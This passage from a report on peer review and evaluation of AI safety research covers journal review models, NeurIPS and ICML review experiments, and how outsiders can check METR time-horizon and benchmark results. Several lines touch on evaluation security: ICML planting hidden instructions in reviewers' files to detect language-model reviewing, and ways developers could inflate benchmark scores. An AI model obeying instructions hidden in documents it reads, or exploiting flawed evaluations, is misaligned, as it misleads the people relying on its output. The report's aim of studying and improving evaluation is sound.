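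This range of backgrounds partly addresses the complaint that AI safety researchers only judge one another. But the board still has ties to AI companies. Benjamin Van Roy, a senior editor and Stanford professor, leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Jacob Tsimerman, one of seven advisers, works at OpenAI. Advisers do not normally handle papers, but one of them may agree to act as an ombudsman and hear complaints against the editors. The Alignment Journal's founders had not settled a policy on conflicts of interest when they published their plans.

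The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has added money, and NTT Research, a corporate laboratory, has given in-kind support. The journal operates under Principles of Intelligence, the parent organisation of a research fellowship, but is expected to become an independent nonprofit.

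### Reviewer abstracts

Readers of an accepted paper usually learn only that it passed review. The Alignment Journal will publish each paper with two abstracts, one by the authors and one by a reviewer. The reviewer's abstract, now called a review summary, describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and identifies who would benefit from reading it.

ILIAD tried reviewer abstracts at ODYSSEY, its 2025 conference. It suggested a length of 150 to 500 words and asked reviewers to describe specific deficiencies without giving an overall verdict. One accepted paper, by Aryeh Brill, presented a mathematical model of how AI systems gain general abilities as they grow. Brill wrote in his abstract that general capabilities "emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale". The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, pointed out that the model leaves out the training process and the availability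 of data, and that it was unclear which parameter values were reasonable. A grant assessor who read only Brill's abstract might think the paper predicts when real systems will make this jump. Spending a few minutes on the reviewer abstract would correct that impression.

Another reviewer described the main theorem of a different paper as "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. A panel weighing the authors' track record would learn much more from that sentence than from the paper's acceptance.

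Authors can ask for changes to a reviewer abstract and, if they cannot agree on the wording, withdraw the paper. A reviewer who wants to avoid a dispute may therefore tone down a serious criticism. The ODYSSEY organisers had worried about conflict but saw very little. Their reviewers may have been both frank and tactful, or some may have held back. Comparing the abstracts with the private reports would help show which.

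Only accepted papers get a reviewer abstract, so the journal will help readers least with the papers that most need a warning. If reviewers find a fatal error, the journal rejects the paper, but the preprint stays online with no notice of the error. The authors may publish the discussion, though they have little reason to if the reviewers were right. Reviewers may post their own comments publicly, but this might reveal who they are.

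### Which papers the journal accepts

The journal's editors judge papers by three criteria:

- Correctness: the claims are worthy of belief, and the authors display serious caveats prominently.
- Insight: the paper advances a principled understanding of intelligent systems. Better benchmark scores are not normally enough.
- Value: for at least some alignment researchers, the paper is the most valuable thing they could read now.

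The last criterion is demanding, because a correct but minor result would fail it and editors have to decide what alignment researchers most need to know. The journal does not require strict novelty, so a paper that brings existing ideas together can qualify. The editors also want more negative results, such as refutations of published work and attempts at formal theories that failed for a reason the authors can explain.

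A submission to the Alignment Journal should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. The journal's examples include a theorem and a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong." This suits researchers whose work has no obvious place at a machine-learning conference. But the editors decline evaluation papers that lack a theoretical or conceptual advance, and they are unlikely to review work on AI governance for now. Governance researchers who need peer review before arXiv will accept their position papers will have to get it elsewhere.

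The journal encourages authors to share code and data but does not require it. If they have not shared what others need to reproduce the work, this should be stated in the reviewer abstract. Reviewers consider how easily someone could reproduce a result, but the acceptance criteria do not include rerunning experiments.

### What reviewers would earn

The founders expected to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Their example pay scale has a base fee of $100 plus $20 per page, not counting appendices. An "excellent" review earns double the base fee. Reviewers also receive $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. The table shows the founders' two examples for a 20-page paper.

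| Payment | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base fee | $500 | $500 |
| Bonus for excellence | None | $500 |
| Bonus for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | None | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

For a paper of this length, the editor's opinion of the review is worth more than the speed bonus, which could not exceed $400. For a five-page note, the base fee is $200, so an excellent review earns an extra $200, the same as finishing two weeks early. Careful reading therefore earns less compared with speed on short papers, although a short proof can be as hard to check as a long one.

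The Alignment Journal's founders thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, since a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. At the rates in the table, two standard reviews and one excellent review would cost $2,700. But the journal must also pay for reviews of papers it rejects. If it spent $3,000 on every paper it reviewed and accepted one in three, it would spend $9,000 on reviewers for each paper it published.

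### The ODYSSEY trial

The ODYSSEY organisers offered less: $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the reviewer abstract. They put the cost at about $850 a paper, for 2.5 reviews averaging $300 each and one reviewer abstract. At least half the reviews must have qualified for the higher rate for the average to reach $300. ILIAD had planned to reserve that rate for "unusually excellent" reviews, so either many of the reviews were very good or the editors applied the standard loosely.

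The trial provides little evidence that payment works. The founders reported on it before they had paid or surveyed the reviewers. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors. This might be a reason to tie pay to the whole exchange, but the founders noted that conference deadlines may also have affected how quickly people worked.

A better experiment would offer payment to a random half of the reviewers and ask editors to rate the reports without knowing who had been offered it. A new journal would need years to collect enough reports for this. The founders acknowledge that their sample is too small for strong statistical tests, so they will probably have to rely on editors' impressions and simple measures such as turnaround times.

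### Objections to paying reviewers

One problem the founders identified is that people who review as a service to their field may lose that motivation once they are paid. They cited Israeli day-care centres, where more parents came late after the centres introduced fines for lateness. But payment might motivate experts who doubt that a new journal is worth their time, since it shows that the editors value their work.

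Reviewers may also argue about their pay, or suspect that editors pay more for favourable reports. ILIAD promised to pay for positive and negative reviews alike, which removes the most obvious incentive to praise a paper. But an editor who likes the paper might still find a favourable review more perceptive, and pay more for it. The founders suggested that reviewers could instead rate one another's reports and split a fixed sum according to the ratings. This would reduce the editor's power, but it might discourage reviewers from contradicting colleagues who help decide their pay.

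Editors could favour their friends, and outsiders might see the scheme as "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money". That could undermine the journal's aim of making the best alignment research recognisable to outsiders. The founders respond to concerns about payment in general by calling it an experiment, which they will change or abandon if it has bad effects. This works for problems that editors will notice, such as late reviews and angry reviewers, but less well for favouritism, which editors may not recognise in themselves. The founders have promised to release aggregated data on the review process. Outsiders could judge the risk better if those data included total payments and how often each editor rated a review excellent.

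Some reviewers cannot accept payment, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the US national laboratories, and foreign graduate students on education visas. The founders plan to let them direct the fee to an American nonprofit, but concede that this is a much weaker incentive. Government scientists are among the reviewers who could best reassure outsiders that the journal is not insular, so losing them would hurt its credibility.

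Language models create another problem for the pay scale. The Alignment Journal does not plan to restrict reviewers' use of them, because a ban would be hard to enforce and the tools can be useful. A reviewer who submitted a chatbot's report on the first day could claim $900 for a 20-page paper at the standard rate, including $400 for speed. ODYSSEY paid only for useful reviews, but the journal's proposed scale sets no such condition for the base fee. The founders would rather rely on reviewers' reputations and past work than police their methods. Refusing to pay for useless reports would be a simple additional safeguard.

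### Public evaluations without acceptance

The Unjournal, whose public evaluations have mainly covered economics and policy, rates papers but does not accept or reject them. It can therefore tell readers what is wrong with a weak paper, whereas the Alignment Journal would reject the paper and normally publish nothing about it.

The Unjournal can also consider work in other formats. In its *Team Discussion* (2026), the organisers asked whether to evaluate a forum post by the philosopher Toby Ord, who argued that one method of improving AI models was close to its effective limit. Ord based his argument on a series of numerical estimates, starting with slopes inferred from charts that had some details removed. An evaluator could check each step without deciding whether the post belonged in a journal. The organisers also asked whether they should cover more technical AI safety research without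 duplicating the Alignment Journal's work.

Grant panels could use such evaluations even if the paper never appeared in a journal. But The Unjournal has to choose what to evaluate, and if it mainly picks prominent work, it will neglect much the same papers as forum readers do. Commissioning evaluations of a few randomly chosen preprints by recent grantees would help correct this. A funder could also pay for an evaluation before renewing a large grant, when there is a finished result to assess and enough money at stake to justify the expense.

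The alignment track at AAAI's 2026 meeting offered a more conventional form of review. Universities and general research councils can recognise an acceptance there more easily than an evaluation from The Unjournal. But the track had a fixed deadline, and funders cannot learn from an acceptance alone which parts of a paper the reviewers found weak.

### Adding a machine's review

AAAI also tested a much cheaper form of review at the same 2026 meeting. According to the Alignment Journal, AAAI used a language model to write one clearly labelled review, with no score or recommendation, for each of 22,977 submissions. The reviews cost less than $1 per paper and took under 24 hours, so cost would be little obstacle to a preprint server or funder doing the same.

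In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the machine's reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality. Some of the largest differences were in finding technical errors and raising points people had not considered. About 47% of reviewers said the machine caught problems humans would struggle to find, but about 49% said it missed things humans would catch. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation. The machine was weak at judging a paper's novelty and importance, and it sometimes misread facts. These are participants' opinions, so the survey does not show how many of the reported errors were real.

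The Unjournal has compared machine and human ratings for a few dozen papers. In its preliminary results, the strongest models agreed with human evaluators about as closely as the evaluators agreed with one another. The margins of error were wide, and agreement between a machine and a human does not prove that either is right. Under its working policy, The Unjournal encourages evaluators to use AI for checks that would be too laborious to do by hand, but discourages them from using it for overall ratings. It also asks them to disclose what they used, ideally with a link to the output.

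The Alignment Journal may buy more specialised machine reports at about $30 each. It would show these to reviewers only after they had submitted their own reports, so that they didn't all start from the same list of faults. A funder could likewise ask assessors for their views on a preprint before giving them the machine report.

| Scheme | What it checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
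| Alignment Journal | Whether arguments, proofs and methods are sound, and whether the paper offers valuable insight | Most governance research and evaluations without theory |
| The Unjournal | The claims and methods of public work it selects | Anything it does not select, including most technical safety research so far |
| AAAI alignment track | Relevance to AI safety, use of earlier research, new ideas and adequate testing | Work that misses the deadline or falls outside the track |
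| AAAI's machine review | Technical errors, overlooked points and presentation | Novelty and importance, which it judged poorly |

### Keeping track of versions

Authors can change a preprint after someone has reviewed it. They may fix the errors a reviewer found, so that the criticism no longer applies, or add a claim that no reviewer has seen. The Alignment Journal will keep a permanent version of each paper it publishes, but authors can still update their copy on arXiv.

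ILIAD considered letting authors in a future journal update their papers almost instantly after publication, while the original stayed available and marked as the reviewed version. Editors could order a second review if someone found a problem or the paper turned out to be more important than expected. The Alignment Journal has chosen a fixed record instead, which is easier to cite. A funder relying on any of these reviews should ask applicants which version the reviewers read and what has changed since.

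## Does machine-learning peer review separate sound work from unsound work?

A funder that excludes unreviewed papers relies on journals and conferences to separate sound research from unsound. In machine learning, they do this only roughly. Reviewers seem to reject most weak papers, but luck plays a large part in which of the others are accepted, and reviewers miss many errors. The best evidence on luck comes from NeurIPS experiments in 2014 and 2021, each of which had two committees judge the same papers.

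### Two committees, the same papers

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the first experiment, in which Cortes and Lawrence, as programme chairs, sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees. By 2021 NeurIPS was receiving more than five times as many papers, and many researchers suspected that its decisions had become more random. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 chairs' repeat of the experiment.

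The NeurIPS organisers chose 10% of papers at random and assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to each. They split them at random into two committees, each of which reviewed its own copy of the paper. The committees did not know that a second copy existed, but the authors did, and the organisers asked them to answer each set of reviews separately. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw.

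| Result | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share expected if both committees had drawn lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee refused | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Suppose a conference receives 440 papers and accepts 100, close to the 2021 rate. A second committee would accept about 49 of those 100 and reject the rest. It would also accept about 51 of the 340 papers that the first committee rejected. A paper that the first committee accepted would therefore be about three times as likely to be accepted by the second as a paper that the first rejected. If the second committee chose at random, it would accept only about 23 of the original 100.

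The 2021 figures have two weaknesses. Some authors put most of their effort into defending the copy with better scores, which may have pushed the two decisions apart. The organisers also counted 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, which could never produce a split decision. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) excludes these papers and reports a disagreement rate of 26.6%.

### Borderline papers and very weak ones

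Two committees can disagree about half of their acceptances and still reliably reject very weak papers. The table divides the same 440 papers into three invented groups, each with its own chance of acceptance, and treats the committees' decisions as independent.

| Group | Papers | Chance with each committee | Accepted by one given committee | Accepted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 90% | 18 | 16 |
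| Middling | 160 | 45% | 72 | 32 |
| Weak | 260 | 4% | 10 | Fewer than 1 |
| Total | 440 | | 100 | 49 |

The overlap is the same as in 2021, yet each committee rejects about 250 of the 260 weak papers. About three-quarters of the split decisions are on middling papers. Even so, one in ten accepted papers is weak, because so many submissions are weak.

The example shows only that this is possible, since other invented groups would fit the totals equally well, but there is some direct evidence for it. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs responsible for split papers what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the chairs said the paper was borderline and the committees had no real disagreement. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee, and in only 7%, they thought the other committee was right. These answers covered 99 of the 203 papers. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic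 Peer Review* (2021) cites an estimate by Shah and colleagues that about 45% of NeurIPS papers in 2015, and 30% in 2016, fell into a "messy middle" where reviewers agreed little more than chance would predict.

Cortes and Lawrence also followed the 2014 papers for seven years. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher review scores tended to receive more citations, but among accepted papers, scores and citations were unrelated. They concluded that the review process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

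Reviewers can consider a paper weak even when it is sound. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues.

### Ranking the best work

In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee chose 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. A funder should therefore give an applicant little extra credit for a spotlight. Beygelzimer and colleagues warned that a much more selective conference would probably make more arbitrary decisions, because it would have to choose among papers that reviewers cannot reliably tell apart.

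The lack of a link between scores and citations is weaker evidence against reviewers than it looks. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and this narrow range makes any relationship hard to detect. Citations also measure attention, which a paper can attract by being useful, fashionable or wrong.

Papers may be hard to rank by importance. Authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected in 2021 considered the rejected one better about a third of the time. Co-authors disagreed just as often about which of their joint papers was better. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports similar disagreement among reviewers, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences between 2017 and 2025. When independent reviewers compared two papers from the same conference, they agreed on the order 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

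### Has growth made decisions more random?

No conference has published a comparable experiment since 2021, so Huang used public reviews to estimate how often two committees would disagree. He fitted a statistical model to scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to separate differences between papers from differences between reviewers. He then simulated two committees for each paper. With the number of reviewers each paper actually had, the simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers in every year from 2017 to 2025. Submissions grew from 489 to 11,663 over that time, but disagreement showed no clear trend.

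Extra reviewers would help somewhat. In the simulation for 2025, raising the number of reviewers from two to four cut disagreement from 30% to 24%. Huang is an independent researcher, and his paper is a new preprint. When he tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it underestimated disagreement with four reviewers per paper, giving 21.9% when the actual figure was 26.6%. The finding that disagreement shows no trend is therefore more believable than the exact level of disagreement.

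His data also stop before the latest surge in submissions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, the third of the large conferences, received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. The 17,310 reviewers in its main track wrote 90,822 reviews, or about five each. ICML found enough reviewers partly by requiring qualified authors to review. A reluctant reviewer with five papers and a deadline has little time to check proofs or look for mistakes in experiments.

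### Finding errors

Two committees can reach the same decision on a paper and miss the same error, so planting a flaw tests whether reviewers find errors more directly than comparing decisions does. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. This is a poor result, but it does not give a general detection rate because some kinds of flaw are much easier to spot than others.

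In the 2021 experiment, NeurIPS rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, after concluding that they had fatal flaws. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Area chairs also described other cases where only one committee noticed an incorrect proof, a methodological mistake or closely related earlier work.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to break the reviews of 298 of these papers into separate points. A typical paper had seven or eight reviewers across the two committees, who raised 27 distinct issues between them. In 81% of cases, only one reviewer raised the issue. From this, they estimated that a single reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that an unlimited supply of similar reviewers would eventually raise. A committee of three or four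 therefore leaves many issues unraised. Many of those issues would be trivial or matters of taste, so the estimate does not mean that reviewers miss 94% of errors.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues used a language model to compare reviewers' criticisms of 101 papers with the text. The model classified 18.2% of the criticisms it could check directly as contradicted by the paper. One reviewer, for example, criticized a paper for not mentioning an earlier study that it discussed. Liu and colleagues had only the final versions, so some authors may have fixed a real omission after the review. Criticisms that both committees made were no more likely to be right than those that only one made.

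Invented references also give some indication of what reviewers check, since a quick search usually exposes them. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, including their workshops. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those were from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. More than 100 had passed review for EMNLP's main programme or its secondary collection of papers.

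Invented references also appear in other fields, on a smaller scale. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that a manual check of the main American conference on computing education found three in 2025 and 17 in 2026. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), citing an earlier outside analysis, reports that at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 had them, about 1% of the total. The authors evidently did not read what they cited, and no reviewer stopped the papers, though an invented reference does not make an experiment wrong.

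### Reviews written with language models

ICML ran a randomised trial in 2026 to see how rules on language models affect reviewing. One group of reviewers could not use language models at all, while the other could use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge a paper or draft the review. Among papers whose authors accepted either rule, Kim and colleagues compared 1,686 that the organisers had randomly moved to the strict rule with 15,191 that stayed under the looser one.

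The rule made almost no difference to the results. ICML accepted 27.0% of papers under the strict rule and 26.5% under the looser one, and average scores were nearly identical. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher. Longer reviews tend to get better ratings, which may explain part of that difference.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers who were banned from using language models admitted using one, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted at least one forbidden use. In a sample of reviews for papers under the ban, a commercial detector classified only about half as fully human-written. Such detectors make mistakes, especially with human text that a machine has polished, but the survey also suggests that the ban often failed.

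The trial therefore compares two rules, and provides little evidence of what would happen if reviewers had a machine do the whole review. Similar acceptance rates also don't show that the groups would have chosen the same papers, or that either chose the sound ones. A funder has no good reason to value an ICML acceptance less because the reviewers worked under the looser rule, though it may reasonably doubt that every review reflects a person's own close reading.

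Language models could also improve reviews. Kim and colleagues describe a study at ICLR 2025 in which Thakkar and colleagues sent reviewers automated comments on their draft reviews. Of those who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, and judges who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative.

### Do papers improve between preprint and publication?

If reviewers greatly improve papers, a preprint should differ noticeably from the published version. Zhou and colleagues say earlier research suggests that most changes are minor. The best-known comparisons cover physics and the life sciences, where journal editors can ask for several rounds of revision. Machine-learning conferences give authors less chance to revise during review, so the changes might be smaller still, though this is a guess.

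These comparisons are also biased because they can only include preprints that were later published, which leaves out those that reviewers rejected. If authors post a paper after a conference accepts it, as some of the researchers Zhou and colleagues interviewed used to do, the "preprint" already contains the reviewers' changes. Small edits can also be important. Adding a sentence to a safety paper to report that an effect disappeared in a second model would barely change the text, but it could change a funder's decision.

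Liu and colleagues' data hint that peer review improves machine-learning papers. Of the reviewers' criticisms that the final papers contradicted, 89% claimed that something was missing. Authors may have added some of that material because a reviewer asked for it. The researchers could not tell how often this happened, because NeurIPS has not released the versions that reviewers read. Comparing papers posted to arXiv before submission with the final texts could give a partial answer, since arXiv keeps old versions.

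One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study said that some authors prefer their original arXiv version to the one they revised to satisfy reviewers. Another thought that reviewers sometimes ruin a paper.

### What a funder can infer

When strong researchers often don't submit, the lack of an acceptance means little, and an acceptance can also become less informative. Suppose again that a field produces 100 strong papers and 100 weak ones, but that a conference accepts 50% of the strong papers it receives and 15% of the weak ones. These rates are invented, though they resemble the chances of a second acceptance in the 2021 experiment. The table shows what happens when some authors don't submit.

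| Who submits | Strong share of accepted papers | Strong share of all other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 77% | 37% |
| 40 strong papers and all the weak ones | 57% | 48% |
| 40 strong papers and 40 weak ones | 77% | 46% |

Acceptance is a useful guide to a paper's quality if everyone submits, and it remains as informative if strong and weak papers are held back at the same rate. It becomes a poor guide if mainly strong papers are held back, because weak papers then make up more of what the conference accepts.

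A funder can ask an applicant whether they submitted the paper and what the reviewers said. Not having submitted it isn't evidence against the paper. One rejection is only weak evidence against it, because a second committee often disagrees, and the rejection may have nothing to do with the paper. In 2026 ICML rejected 497 papers because an author had used a language model to review someone else's work in breach of the ban. ICML detected this by hiding instructions in the files it sent to reviewers.

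Several rejections are more worrying, but the funder should still look at the reasons. A specialist funder need not be concerned if reviewers found the work too narrow for a general conference. But if they found that the control experiment was missing, the applicant should be able to point to it or explain why the result holds without it.

Conference acceptance is somewhat useful to a funder that cannot judge the research itself. It is public, applicants cannot award it to themselves, and accepted papers are more likely to win the approval of other qualified readers. It does not mean that anyone ran the code, checked the references or repeated the experiment. If a large grant depends on one result, the funder should pay a specialist to check that result, even if a conference has accepted the paper.

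## Can outsiders check safety evaluations?

A specialist paid by a funder to check an important result needs enough material to do so. The paper alone is usually enough for a mathematical proof, but to repeat a safety evaluation, an outsider needs the same version of the model, the same test tasks, the software that let the model use tools, and the rules for scoring its answers. The developer controls access to the model, and evaluators often keep their tasks secret, so reviewers may see little more than the final scores.

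### Closed models, secret tasks and slow reviews

Developers of closed models let outsiders send requests to a model but do not release the model itself. They can change or withdraw it while reviewers are still reading a paper about it. Outsiders also may not be able to tell from the product's name which model answered. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, notes that when a request triggered the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, Anthropic could pass it to a different model, Opus 4.8. Safety evaluators ask dangerous questions on purpose, so this could affect their tests more than most.

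Evaluators have two reasons to keep tasks secret. A developer may train a model on public tasks, even by accident, which raises its score without making the model more capable. Some tasks are also dangerous to publish, such as detailed questions about making a pathogen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published only about 15% of the tasks behind its best-known measure, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the other tasks for ambiguous instructions or scoring errors.

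Reviewers are also slow compared with developers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that testing a model typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, and authors wait more than four months between the NeurIPS submission deadline and a decision. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons were growing about sixfold in nine months. At that rate, they would more than double during the wait for a NeurIPS decision.

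### How old is the evidence when it appears?

Iacono examined 40 studies of generative AI published between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026. For each, he counted the days from the release of the newest model tested until the study appeared.

| Type of publication | Studies | Median age of newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 25 | 395 days |
| Preprints | 14 | 56 days |
| Laboratory report | 1 | 49 days |
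| All | 40 | 281 days |

In 35 of the studies, at least one of the tested models already had a successor in the same family. Only three studies clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor, and a fourth added a late test on a newer model. Seven studies identified the exact version they used. Anyone trying to repeat one of the others would have to guess which version a name such as "ChatGPT" referred to.

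The gap of almost a year between journal articles and preprints does not measure the delay caused by peer review. Iacono chose the studies to cover a wide range of subjects, including medicine and education, rather than at random. Medical researchers may have begun with older models than the machine-learning researchers who posted preprints. Preprints can also rely on old evidence. In three that appeared on 15 July 2026, the newest models tested were about 455 to 722 days old. Iacono selected and coded the studies alone, with help from a language model, and produced the paper in two days. His audit provides useful examples, but it cannot show how common old evidence is in AI safety.

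An old result can still be right. Iacono distinguishes a model's age from "claim currency", his term for how well the evidence still supports the conclusion. Claims that AI cannot do something go out of date quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and that its successor GPT-5 scored 74.9%, though the test conditions also differed. Findings about how people respond to AI may last longer. In safety research, a report that one model refused every dangerous request could be obsolete within months, while a demonstration that a scoring method is easy to game might matter for years.

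Iacono suggests that authors date their claims, describe the exact system they tested, and, when the paper is accepted, add a note about what has changed since the tests. He does not ask them to rerun everything whenever a new model comes out, but if a conclusion is likely to have changed, they could repeat a few representative tests on a newer model. A funder could ask for the same note when an applicant relies on an old evaluation.

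### METR's time horizons

METR introduced its time-horizon measure in a preprint in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes, which means that o3 would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long, not that it could work alone for 110 minutes.

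To calculate a time horizon, METR first pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The slope, *β*, determines how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. It matters most for the 80% time horizon, the length of task the model completes four times out of five. That horizon is *h* multiplied by (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>. If a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 80% horizon is three hours when *β* is 1 and about 70 minutes when *β* is 0.6.

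Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation also penalized steep slopes. Statisticians often add such penalties, called regularization, to stop a curve from following random noise, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, most tasks in the collection are shorter than the time horizon, so few results show where success drops below half. A shallower curve reaches that point later, which makes the model look more capable. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, enough to reduce 15 hours to 12. Those of earlier models changed less.

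METR announced the mistake itself and listed the correction among its work in its *Progress Report* (2026). METR did not say whether a staff member or an outsider had found the mistake. Conference reviewers of the original paper could have questioned the penalty, but they could not have seen its effect on models released a year later. METR keeps adding models to its website, and no conference reviews the additions.

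### What outsiders could and could not check

METR publishes its analysis code and the models' results, so outsiders can redo its calculations without seeing the hidden tasks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, did this before the correction. It described METR's curve-fitting in some detail and criticised several choices, but did not mention the penalty. It mainly found that four growth curves fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

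The author thought that METR's 80% horizon described a task of average difficulty for its length. METR researchers explained in the comments that it was closer to the success rate on a randomly chosen task of that length, which is lower because some tasks are unusually hard. The author accepted this, and after another comment added an analysis that included older models. Conference reviewers and authors have similar exchanges, but here anyone could read the discussion and rerun the analysis.

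After the correction, METR examined how much other reasonable choices would change its results. The table shows the effect of each on the 50% horizon. Several figures are rough, and they cannot simply be added together.

| Change | Effect on 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken penalty | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using other plausible curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
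| Leaving out the public tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, from about 12 hours to 7 |
| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Allowing for errors in human times | Perhaps 25% to 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, which could have explained why the estimate dropped without them. Simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised the tasks that drove the result. METR suspected that the model was just good at this type of task, and that a handful of tasks can change the overall estimate.

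METR also found that better performance could lower a model's score. When it changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which moved the point of 50% success to longer tasks. A reviewer would be unlikely to notice this without running the code.

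The mistake was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already reported. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), written by a METR employee, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR has few long tasks, and it timed people on only five of the 31 that last eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

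Other critics questioned METR's choice of tasks and of the people it timed, problems that more careful curve-fitting would not solve. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 fell. The topic of each task was public, so a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected that the tasks were contrived and that METR had timed a very small, biased sample of its peers.

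The most thorough statistical check is Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), which reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. They found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted held-out results better than the version of METR's method they used for comparison. They did not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

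With only partial access, these researchers could test METR's statistics but not judge the quality of tasks they could not read. Outsiders also cannot confirm METR's figures by checking them against Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which takes its values directly from METR's analysis.

### Faulty test questions

Audits of two well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) found that many of the problems were faulty. Evaluators use scores on benchmarks like these to judge how capable a model is, though neither benchmark measures safety directly.

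SWE-bench Verified scores a model's code fixes by running automated tests on them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the full set. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark could be much lower because OpenAI deliberately chose the hardest problems, but it would still be about 16% even if every other problem were sound. Leading models had also seen some of the problems during training.

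The tests can also be too lenient. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the repairs that pass SWE-bench's tests, according to a blog review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Some of these repairs broke other code or did not fix the fault.

FrontierMath contains very difficult mathematics problems, most of which its developers keep private. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version addressing errors in 42% of all the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Unlike OpenAI's figure, this is a share of the whole benchmark, so the two percentages can't be compared to judge which benchmark was worse. Keeping the problems private makes it harder for AI developers to train on them, but it also means fewer mathematicians can spot a wrong answer.

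A reviewer who reads a nine-page paper about a benchmark cannot work through hundreds of problems. Authors could give reviewers a random sample of items, with the model's failed answers, and pay experts to check them. If the tests reject correct answers, a model will look less capable than it is, which is a serious fault when a developer argues that a low score shows the model is safe to release.

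### A reproducibility rule for safety claims

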